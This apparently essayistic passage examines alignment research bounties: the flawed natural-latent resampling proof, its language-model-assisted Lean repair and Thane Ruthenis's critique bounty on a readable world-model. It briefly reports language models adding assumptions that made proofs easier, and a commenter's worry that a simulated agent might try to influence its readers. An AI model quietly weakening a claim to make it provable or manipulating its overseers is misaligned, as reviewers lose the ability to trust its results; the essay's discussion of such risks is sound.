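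Before anyone found the mistake, Jeremy Gillen commented under the lemma that the shrinking step felt like magic and made him "kinda suspicious". He and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty to get experience with such proofs, but the sponsors' proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to work through it and improve the limit instead. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) recall that they found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days verifying it.

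Harwood and Gillen got the first sign of a problem from a numerical search, which produced a case in which the error grew more than tenfold, although the lemma allowed a factor of only nine. In the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, one of them described spending a full day looking for a bug in the code before doubting the proof. Wentworth and Lorell had already found similar cases but dismissed them as numerical error. Harwood and Gillen repeated the calculation with much more precise arithmetic, and the case still exceeded the bound. With Lorell's help, they then found cases in which the factor has no limit.

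In a simple example of this, X₁ is a fair coin flip. X₂ matches X₁, except that in one trial in a million X₁ is tails and X₂ is heads. If X₁ is heads, L is the result of a second fair coin flip. If X₁ is tails, L is tails.

In the rare trial, a person who sees only X₂ thinks L could be heads or tails when it can only be tails, which adds one bit of error. Over a million trials, L therefore has a total redundancy error of about 1 bit. Suppose L′ is drawn from X₂ alone. In the rare trial, L′ follows the false report, so half the time it is heads even though X₁ is tails. A person who sees only X₁ gave that outcome a chance of one in a million, so it adds about 20 bits of error when it happens. The total error for L′ is about 9.7 bits per million trials, more than nine times the original. The factor is nearly 20 if the false report happens once in a trillion trials, and it keeps growing as the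 report gets rarer.

### A different measure, then a different proof

At first the sponsors thought more careful accounting might fix the flaw. A few updates later, they saw a more than 80% chance that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw" for a large part of their theory. After checking the counterexample, they never disputed that it was real, and they worked in public with the people who found it.

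On 31 October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired the resampling step by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares one distribution directly with another, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with the average of the two. The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so the surprise from any outcome is at most one bit, and the 20-bit surprise in the coin example can't occur. With this measure, Lorell proved that each error of the resampled latent is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

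A commenter defended the old measure because it captures how much worse a mind predicts or compresses its data when it uses the wrong model, and the theory is about which models minds will prefer. Lorell wanted a better justification before switching to the new measure, so the bounty's original claim remained open.

Harwood and Gillen continued part-time. The worst case they found for pairs of two-valued variables had a total deterministic error 1.82 times the total stochastic error, and they found nothing reliably worse when they searched over three-valued variables. They took this as moderately strong evidence that the conjecture was true. Harwood had already pointed out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that a constant latent or a copy of one variable is always available, so the best deterministic latent is never worse than the better of the two. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent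 could be much better than these simple ones.

A commenter showed, with an example like the three coins, that this hope could not succeed in general. In that example, the constant and the copies each have an error of one bit, while the shared coin has none. Harwood and Gillen accepted the objection. They also guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the problem within a year or two.

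It took seven months. On 11 August 2026, Lorell, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, announced a proof that he had produced with language models over about a month. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem says that, for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent satisfies

total deterministic error ≤ 1771 × total error of any stochastic latent

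The factor of 1771 is far worse than the 9 in the failed proof, and its size matters because a constant latent is always available. If two variables share 10 bits of information, a constant latent has an error of 10 bits. The theorem improves on that only when the stochastic error is below 10 ÷ 1771, or about 0.006 bits. With a factor of 7, it would improve on it for stochastic errors up to about 1.4 bits.

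Other people soon lowered the number. A contributor using the language model Fable got it down to 698, further proofs brought it to 517 and then 96, and a rewritten proof that combined several people's work lowered it to below 7. Lorell had expected the true value to be about 1.84, based on his experiments, but contributors found cases that rule this out, and one reported a computer calculation showing that the true value is above 2.

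Even a factor below 7 might not have met the bounty's terms, and Wentworth and Lorell would have had to judge whether it did. The new theorem bounds the sum of the three errors, whereas the bounty limited the largest. If each stochastic error is ε, they total 3ε, so a factor of 7 guarantees only that no deterministic error exceeds 21ε. Wentworth and Lorell had said that 2ε or 3ε would be fine.

### What was cheap to judge

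Lean lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. Lorell had not checked the details of his proof very carefully and did not publish a version in ordinary prose. But a judge still has to check that the statement proved in Lean is the intended claim. One commenter, who had seen language models add assumptions that made proofs easier, had independently written the conjecture in Lean without AI before Lorell's post. A little extra code was enough to adapt Lorell's proof to that version.

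This was a sensible precaution, as a later episode shows. A contributor announced a machine-checked extension to any number of variables, then noticed that it covered a weaker kind of latent than intended. Although the machine check was correct, the contributor had to repair the result.

Counterexamples to exact claims were also quick to settle. One contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one. Another participant posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Let X₂ be a noisy copy of a fair coin X₁, and let the stochastic latent reveal X₁ only one time in a hundred. This reduces the mediation error by 1% and adds only 1% of the redundancy error that always revealing X₁ would add. A deterministic latent cannot reveal something only occasionally. It must either reveal nothing, which leaves the mediation error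 too high, or add at least the full redundancy error, which is a hundred times as large. The contributor agreed that the stronger claim was false and began to look at a weaker one.

A proof in prose was much harder to judge. Wentworth and Lorell knew the subject better than anyone and had strong reasons to get the theorem right, yet their mistake went unnoticed for about eight weeks while readers congratulated them. They would probably have paid a stranger $500 for the same proof in July 2025. Sponsors of bounties on theorems could protect themselves by holding back part of the prize until other people have had time to look for gaps, or by asking for a machine-checked proof, though requiring Lean in 2025 might have meant getting no entries.

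### Who earned the money, and who did the work

None of the announcements names an outsider who received money from either bounty. When the sponsors published their proof, they jokingly claimed the first $500 for themselves and reduced the second offer to $500. After the proof failed, they withdrew their claim to have solved the problem, but their notice does not make clear whether the first offer had reopened.

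Harwood and Gillen received thanks but no bounty, though the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded Harwood's part of the work. Even if the bounty had remained open, its original terms would have been little help to them. The terms covered a proof of the conjecture and perhaps a counterexample, but Harwood and Gillen refuted one step of an argument for a claim that turned out to be true. Marta's first draft would have rewarded them because it offered a separate payment for each gap in a proof.

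The bounty still deserves some credit, because they had set out to solve the problem it posed. But they said they wanted experience with the proofs, and they kept working for months after the offer had closed. They might have been attracted without any money if the sponsors had stated the problem clearly and said they were stuck on it. The $500 was also very little for such a hard problem. If each sponsor spent 500 hours on it in those four months, the bounty would have paid one of them a dollar an hour.

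People also worked on lowering the 1771 without pay. The number served as a public score that anyone could check, much like the leaderboards that Maxwell's commenter recommended for breakers. Someone opened a prediction market on how low it would go. This kind of competition needs a number to beat, which most objections to an agenda do not provide.

Wentworth and Lorell could have opened a second, smaller bounty for errors on the day they closed the first. Sponsors benefit most from fresh readers just after finishing a long proof, when they least want to keep checking it. The two planned to rewrite a paper around the result and expected it to support nearly all their later work on natural latents, so finding a hidden mistake could have been worth far more than $500 to them.

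### The questions outside the theorem

It was unclear how much the claim mattered. The sponsors had called it a bottleneck for months, but a contributor to the later proofs, who had used many tokens on them, doubted that it was particularly important to the wider agenda and described it as a fun challenge.

Proving the theorem also doesn't test whether its premises hold for real minds. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but people want to understand advanced AI partly because it may predict things they cannot. To apply the theorem to a neural network, researchers would also have to find the relevant latents inside it, and the concepts people care about would have to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

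ARC's diamond example shows why the last requirement is difficult. The theorem measures average error, so it can hold almost perfectly while a translation fails in rare cases. Suppose a thief puts a convincing fake video in front of the camera one time in a million, and the footage is otherwise reliable. The footage then leaves only about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. A translation could be that accurate on average and still be wrong about every such theft. A system that searches for actions that produce good-looking footage could then make those thefts common.

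A critic who raised this objection in 2025 would not have qualified for the $500, because both the objection and the conjecture could be true. Also in 2025, Ruthenis, whose agenda builds on natural latents, offered money for objections to a whole plan.

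## Small bounties on a whole agenda: Thane Ruthenis's offer of 2025

Ruthenis offered to pay up to $100 for an objection to any part of his plan, from its mathematics to its purpose. The offer came with a long account of the plan, and readers argued with him about nearly every step.

### A world-model without an agent

A world-model is a body of knowledge about how the world works. Ruthenis hopes people could read a powerful one to learn, for example, how to raise adult intelligence, copy a mind into a computer or align an AI. Today's AI systems store their knowledge as numbers that nobody can read, and a system able to discover much more might be an agent with goals of its own. Ruthenis wants to avoid both problems. He thinks reading his world-model would be like studying a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook.

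In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis starts from the observation that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, yet understand a body through its organs, tissues and cells. He infers that the world itself divides into steps, each simple to someone who has understood the earlier ones, and that data compression would reveal them.

Suppose we have fifty photographs of the same dog. Each takes 1,000 bits to describe, and 600 of those bits describe features of the dog that are the same in every photograph. Describing each photograph separately takes 50,000 bits. Describing the shared features once and adding the other 400 bits for each photograph takes 600 + 50 × 400 = 20,600 bits. A search for the shortest description will therefore favour one with a separate entry for the dog.

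Ruthenis would measure length in a language that people know, such as Python, to keep the result readable. If the compressed model needs unfamiliar concepts, it has to include definitions of them in Python, and he expects the shortest definitions to build on one another in simple steps. A neural network would be a long definition because each of its numbers adds to the length.

Each of the three subproblems has its own difficulty. Natural latents deal with information that several things share, but learning concepts also involves information that things carry only in combination. If you toss two coins, neither one alone gives any information about whether they match. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025), Ruthenis describes a dog as a mixture of both kinds. No single atom shows that it belongs to a dog. A head or a strand of DNA does, but only because its many atoms are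 arranged in the right way.

Recognising a known concept is hard because it can appear in different data. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025) gives the example of a glider, a pattern that travels across the grid of cells in the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation. The glider occupies different cells as it moves, so a program that studies fixed cells will lose track of it. The third subproblem, assembling datasets, arises because the other two depend on each other. A program needs many samples of a thing to learn the concept, but it has to recognise the thing to collect them.

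### The terms

Ruthenis called his criticism bounty "red-teaming". It paid $5 to $100 for pointing out an important problem that he had overlooked and that changed his mind. His information bounty, "blue-teaming", paid the same amounts. Both paid more for contributions with greater impact, and they shared a pool of $500.

These terms closely resemble Marta's second draft. Ruthenis warned that most attempts to find holes would earn nothing, because he already knew of many small gaps and of the main ways the project could fail. He named some of these in his account of the plan but did not publish a full list. But critics could send him one-sentence objections first.

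This saves work for both sides. Suppose a critic has ten objections, each of which takes an hour to write out. One is new to Ruthenis and worth $50. If she writes out all ten, she earns $5 an hour. If she lists them in half an hour and then writes out the one he picks, she earns $50 for an hour and a half, or about $33 an hour. He reads ten sentences and one argument instead of ten arguments, and she learns from his choice which flaws he already knows about.

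However, an objection can sound familiar at a glance even when the critic has new reasons to think the usual fixes would fail. Christiano wanted reasons of this kind from his critics in 2018.

Ruthenis gave readers more direction for the information bounty. He asked for a better definition of information that exists only in combination at the end of Part 1. At the end of Part 2, he asked for existing research on structures that change from one sample to the next. A reader who knew of such a paper could tell it was relevant before sending it.

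### Agents outside the model and inside it

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, doubted that anyone could get a good world-model without an agent. He thought that there is no end to what one could learn about the world, and that only an agent that wants something can decide what is worth studying. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could study whether a sheep's diet affects the wrinkles in its wool, and the number of possible inventions is larger still.

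Ruthenis replied that people could make that decision by choosing the training data, and that the model would not need to contain every invention in advance. People can imagine a triangular light bulb when they need one because they already have the concepts of a triangle and a bulb. An operator could combine the model's concepts in the same way.

This answers the first half of the objection better than the second. A model with 10,000 concepts allows about 167 billion combinations of three. An operator who checked one every second would need more than 5,000 years, so she must already have a good idea of which concepts to combine. If people can't judge that, something else has to search for them, and Byrnes's objection applies again.

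Another commenter worried that the model might contain agents. People shape much of what happens, so a model that predicts the news has to predict what politicians and criminals will do. A detailed enough simulation of a clever person might realise that it is a simulation and try to influence whoever reads the results. The commenter thought that ruling this out with any certainty would require solving the alignment problem, which Ruthenis was trying to avoid having to do.

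Ruthenis already counted this among the main ways the plan could fail. He suggested either leaving agents out of the data, since a model of biology or physics might be enough, or finding a formal definition of an agent and banning anything that fits it. He also expected that the model would rarely simulate anyone in detail, because it would predict using general rules, much as a mathematician can write sin(*x*) instead of adding up an infinite series.

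The commenter answered that people had chosen and recorded all the data, so traces of agents would remain even in physics and biology, and that removing them could make the model unreliable. Ruthenis agreed about the traces and said he had considered hiding them by mixing in artificial data, but he thought this might work for mathematics and probably not for physics or biology. This was a substantial concession, because biology was one of the ways he had proposed to keep agents out. The objection still did not qualify for the bounty, because he already knew about the danger.

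### Whether anyone could build it

A researcher in program induction, the search for programs that explain given data, thought the plan needed a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to its central problem. Ruthenis replied that almost any project looks impossible from the perspective of the wrong field, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed, before the car, to require a revolution in horse breeding.

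The researcher accepted that a new approach can overturn a field but could not see what was new in this one. People in program induction had used neural networks for years and had proposed hierarchies of concepts for decades. The researcher also asked whether work on natural abstractions, the wider programme that includes natural latents, had produced any practical method. This was a good reply, because the story of the car shows only that detours sometimes exist, and plenty of people have left an established field for a different approach without success.

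Ruthenis wrote that this was "the sort of poking-of-holes I was looking for". He promised to send his reasons for optimism privately and asked the researcher to post an opinion of them afterwards. The public exchange ends there, with no mention of payment.

Under *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, a reader suggested that if the aim is to enhance adult intelligence, Ruthenis should first spend one to six months trying to do that directly. The reader thought he would at least learn what data the world-model needs. Ruthenis answered that general methods often beat specialised ones, as large language models have in many areas of language processing, and that work on intelligence enhancement would face regulation and slow experiments. But a treatment found in a world-model would face the same regulators and need the same trials. His first point is stronger, though it doesn't show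 that the proposed months would be wasted in a plan he expects to take years.

### Whether anyone could read it

The plan depends on the claim that people can read their own world-models, which Ruthenis used as evidence that a readable model is possible. One commenter thought the claim plainly false, arguing that people who ride bicycles cannot explain how they do it, that painting takes years to learn although everyone can see, and that native speakers have to be taught the grammar they already use correctly.

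Ruthenis acknowledged that he should have anticipated this, but replied that people can still retrieve and reason with a vast number of concepts, such as "cat" and "tree", and that this conscious knowledge includes all of science and technology. The commenter objected that science is a poor example because it is a joint effort, so only ideas that people can explain to one another enter it. A single scientist's sense of which problem to work on is much harder to put into words.

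Translation had raised the same difficulty for iterated amplification. It is less serious here, because Ruthenis wants a readable result and does not mind if the process that finds it is unreadable. But the commenter also roughly guessed that a readable model might be only as useful as an ordinary one from four generations earlier. If so, people could read the world-model and still find it too weak for its purpose.

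The next objection was based on a theorem that Shane Legg published in 2006. It concerns complexity, measured as the length of the shortest program that produces something. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and always output a different digit. The second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, but the predictor gets every digit of its output wrong. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must therefore be nearly a million bits long. The commenter who raised the theorem concluded that an AI is unlikely to be both powerful and easy to interpret.

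Ruthenis had not studied the theorem in depth, but his answer was sound. Wikipedia is also far too long for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they can find the article they want. Legg's result sets a minimum length for a predictor but doesn't limit how well people can organise it. When a reader raised a similar theorem under *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis added that such results usually concern objects in general and ignore the structure that makes practical problems solvable.

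The plan therefore relies heavily on the world having the right structure. Another commenter pointed out that even some short Python programs are hard to understand, so a readable language does not guarantee a readable model. Ruthenis agreed that he was partly counting on the universe not to require such programs.

### The $20 objection

He tried to justify that hope in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* (2025). If a universe has lasting high-level patterns, such as those of chemistry or evolution, one can describe its history briefly by stating the patterns and then correcting the details. Anyone who expects the universe to be simple should therefore expect such patterns.

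A critic pointed out that if the basic laws of physics are simple, those laws and the starting state already generate the whole history, so a description of cells or markets would only make the account longer. The critic thought constant random noise might close this gap in the argument, because high-level patterns survive noise better than fine details do.

Ruthenis first tried to show that the patterns would at least shorten the description of the starting state. After several more attempts, he wrote "none of that actually helps; you're right". A universe needs only one moment that is easy to describe, and everything before and after it could be chaotic.

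He then proposed a repair, which a small example can illustrate. Let the state of a universe be a number between 0 and 1. At each step, double it and drop any whole number:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = 2*x*ₜ − (the whole-number part of 2*x*ₜ)

In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and discards the first. Finding the first digit of the state at each of a thousand moments therefore requires a thousand digits of the starting number. If those digits are random, describing them takes about a thousand bits. But if the history alternates between the lower and upper halves of the range, the digits are 010101 and so on, and "repeat 01 five hundred times" is enough to describe them. A longer history requires more digits of the starting number, but patterns in the history shorten the description of those digits, so patterned histories are simpler after all.

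Ruthenis called the exchange "pretty useful", said he was "currently feeling $20" and asked the critic to send payment details privately. The thread does not show whether he paid. This is the only award in the discussions of the five posts, although he may have made others in private or elsewhere on the site.

The sum seems reasonable under Ruthenis's terms. The critic changed Ruthenis's mind about a supporting argument, but Ruthenis proposed a repair almost at once and his plan did not change. He had written in the same post that his main reason for believing the world is readable was that it looks that way. The repair also has problems. The critic later observed that if the starting state can contain unlimited detail, it is surprising that the laws of physics are so simple. Another reader accepted none of the post's arguments from simplicity.

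It is unclear which of the two bounties Ruthenis had in mind. The critic had found a flaw and, by mentioning noise, had also pointed towards the repair, since unspecified digits of the starting state affect later events much as noise would. Separate offers would have been awkward to apply to such a comment, but the two bounties shared a pool and had the same range of payments, so there was no need to distinguish between them.

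### Objections that came back as risks

Ruthenis has since divided the remaining work into five steps: define a well-structured world-model, specify an algorithm that extracts one from data, prove the algorithm safe, find a version fast enough to be practical, and write the code. He gives himself a 50% chance of finishing the theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He is optimistic overall but sees serious risks in two of the steps.

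Proving safety might require the general theory of agents that Ruthenis had hoped to avoid. The commenter on simulated agents had made nearly this point in 2025. Ruthenis was already aware of it then, since his original post listed the safety problem among the reasons he might cut the project back.

The other risk is that a practical algorithm might depend on an insight as large as deep learning. Ruthenis compares this to trying to invent modern AI without knowing calculus, or even knowing what was missing. He thinks such a gap is unlikely but could doom the whole plan. The program-induction researcher had also warned that the plan might require a revolution, and Ruthenis had answered with the story about the car. But the researcher was sceptical about the whole approach, while Ruthenis is worried about one step. Ruthenis does not credit the researcher or any other critic with his change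 in emphasis, and he may have reached it alone. Still, the researcher's objection came closer than any other in the thread to what Ruthenis now regards as the greatest danger, and it earned no public award.

A bounty that pays at once will often undervalue doubts about whether a method can ever run, because these may take years to settle, while a gap in an argument is visible as soon as someone points it out. A sponsor could keep part of the pool and review the old comments after a year, when it is easier to see which ones were right.

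### Paying for help

Ruthenis's profile still carried the offer in March 2026 and listed 59 comments on the five posts, many of them his own replies. The opening post had 33 comments. Part 3, on assembling datasets, had two, although Ruthenis knew least about that problem and had said he would consider almost anything related to it. Readers need to understand the earlier parts before they can help with the third, and Part 1 alone takes 23 minutes to read by the site's estimate. Few people will do that reading for an award of $5 to $100 unless the subject already interests them.

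One commenter on Part 1 did help, by suggesting that Ruthenis look for information shared between groups of variables instead of between single ones. For example, a dog's head and its DNA are both groups of atoms, and you can identify the dog from either. Ruthenis used the idea to work out a new definition, said it felt more correct than his own, and thanked the commenter. The suggestion answered one of the questions he had set for the information bounty, but he named no sum in the thread. This looks inconsistent with the $20 for a flaw in a supporting argument, unless he paid the commenter privately.

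Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, set more definite terms for an information bounty. It asked for evidence on 21 beliefs and offered $20 whether the evidence supported a belief or counted against it, with bonuses of $50. Paying equally for both directions avoids the bias of AI Impacts' bounty on technological jumps, and listing specific beliefs helps people know what to look for. However, the collection can still be lopsided if more has been written on one side of a question, and $20 is enough for passing on a paper that someone already knows, but not for a new experiment. This kind of bounty suits a sponsor who suspects that the evidence exists but has not seen it. A fixed price per item would have worked badly for Ruthenis, who needed people to invent something.

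### Ideas that are unsafe to publish

Ruthenis asked people to send some of their ideas privately, because his plan needs a very powerful compression algorithm that could also help somebody build a dangerous AI. One commenter noted that companies had quickly turned the last comparable advance, the transformer architecture behind language models, into systems that act as agents. Ruthenis would share such work only with people who understood the risk and could keep the work secret. The commenter was unconvinced, and expected that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would have given similar assurances when they started.

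The concern is reasonable, but privacy removes much of the benefit of an open bounty. Ruthenis continued his discussion with Byrnes by email and replied to the program-induction researcher in private messages. Later critics cannot learn from either conversation, and outsiders cannot tell whether Ruthenis answered the objections or paid for them. This affects the most important criticism most, because a critic who asks how the algorithm could possibly work is asking for the part that Ruthenis cannot safely publish.

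Software companies have a partial solution to this problem. Someone who finds a security flaw reports it privately, and both sides publish the details after the company fixes it. An idea for a more powerful algorithm can't be fixed in this way, so there may never be a safe date to publish it. A sponsor could still announce which step had drawn a serious objection, how much the objection earned and whether the critic was satisfied with the answer. Ruthenis took a step in this direction by asking the researcher to post an opinion, but this relied on the researcher to do it.

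### Bounties as a signal to funders

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis follows the bounties with an appeal for funding. He expected support only from the Long-Term Future Fund and wanted other funders in case it changed its priorities. He estimated that $40,000 would cover a year of work and that he could use up to $200,000. On his profile, the offer to pay critics appears directly below a request for funders.

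A funder may well count it in a plan's favour that the researcher invites attacks on it, because doing so looks confident and honest. The invitation is informative, though, only if the owner of a bad plan would lose more by making it than the owner of a good one. When the owner judges the entries and pays from a fixed pool, either owner risks little. The whole $500 is 1.25% of Ruthenis's $40,000 yearly budget, so he could pay out all of it and still break even if the offer raised his chance of a $40,000 grant by 1.25 percentage points.

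Nothing in the discussions suggests that he made the offer for this reason. He answered critics at length, told readers in advance that he expected significant parts of the plan to be wrong, and admitted a mistake where potential funders could see it, which probably hurt him more than paying $20 did. The public discussion could also hurt his chances of getting funded. One commenter hoped that funders would not count on the plan reaching its goal before AI systems could do AI research by themselves. The commenter argued that computing power grows much faster than the supply of researchers, so developers will keep scaling up AI that nobody can read.

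The conflict of interest would matter most if somebody found a fatal flaw. A researcher who sponsors a bounty while looking for next year's salary can easily concede a point about the origin of the universe, but would find it much harder to accept that the project should stop. A funder who wants to know whether the plan is sound could put up the prize money and choose the judge. It could also promise Ruthenis a few months' pay if a critic succeeds, so that he would not immediately lose his income by admitting defeat.
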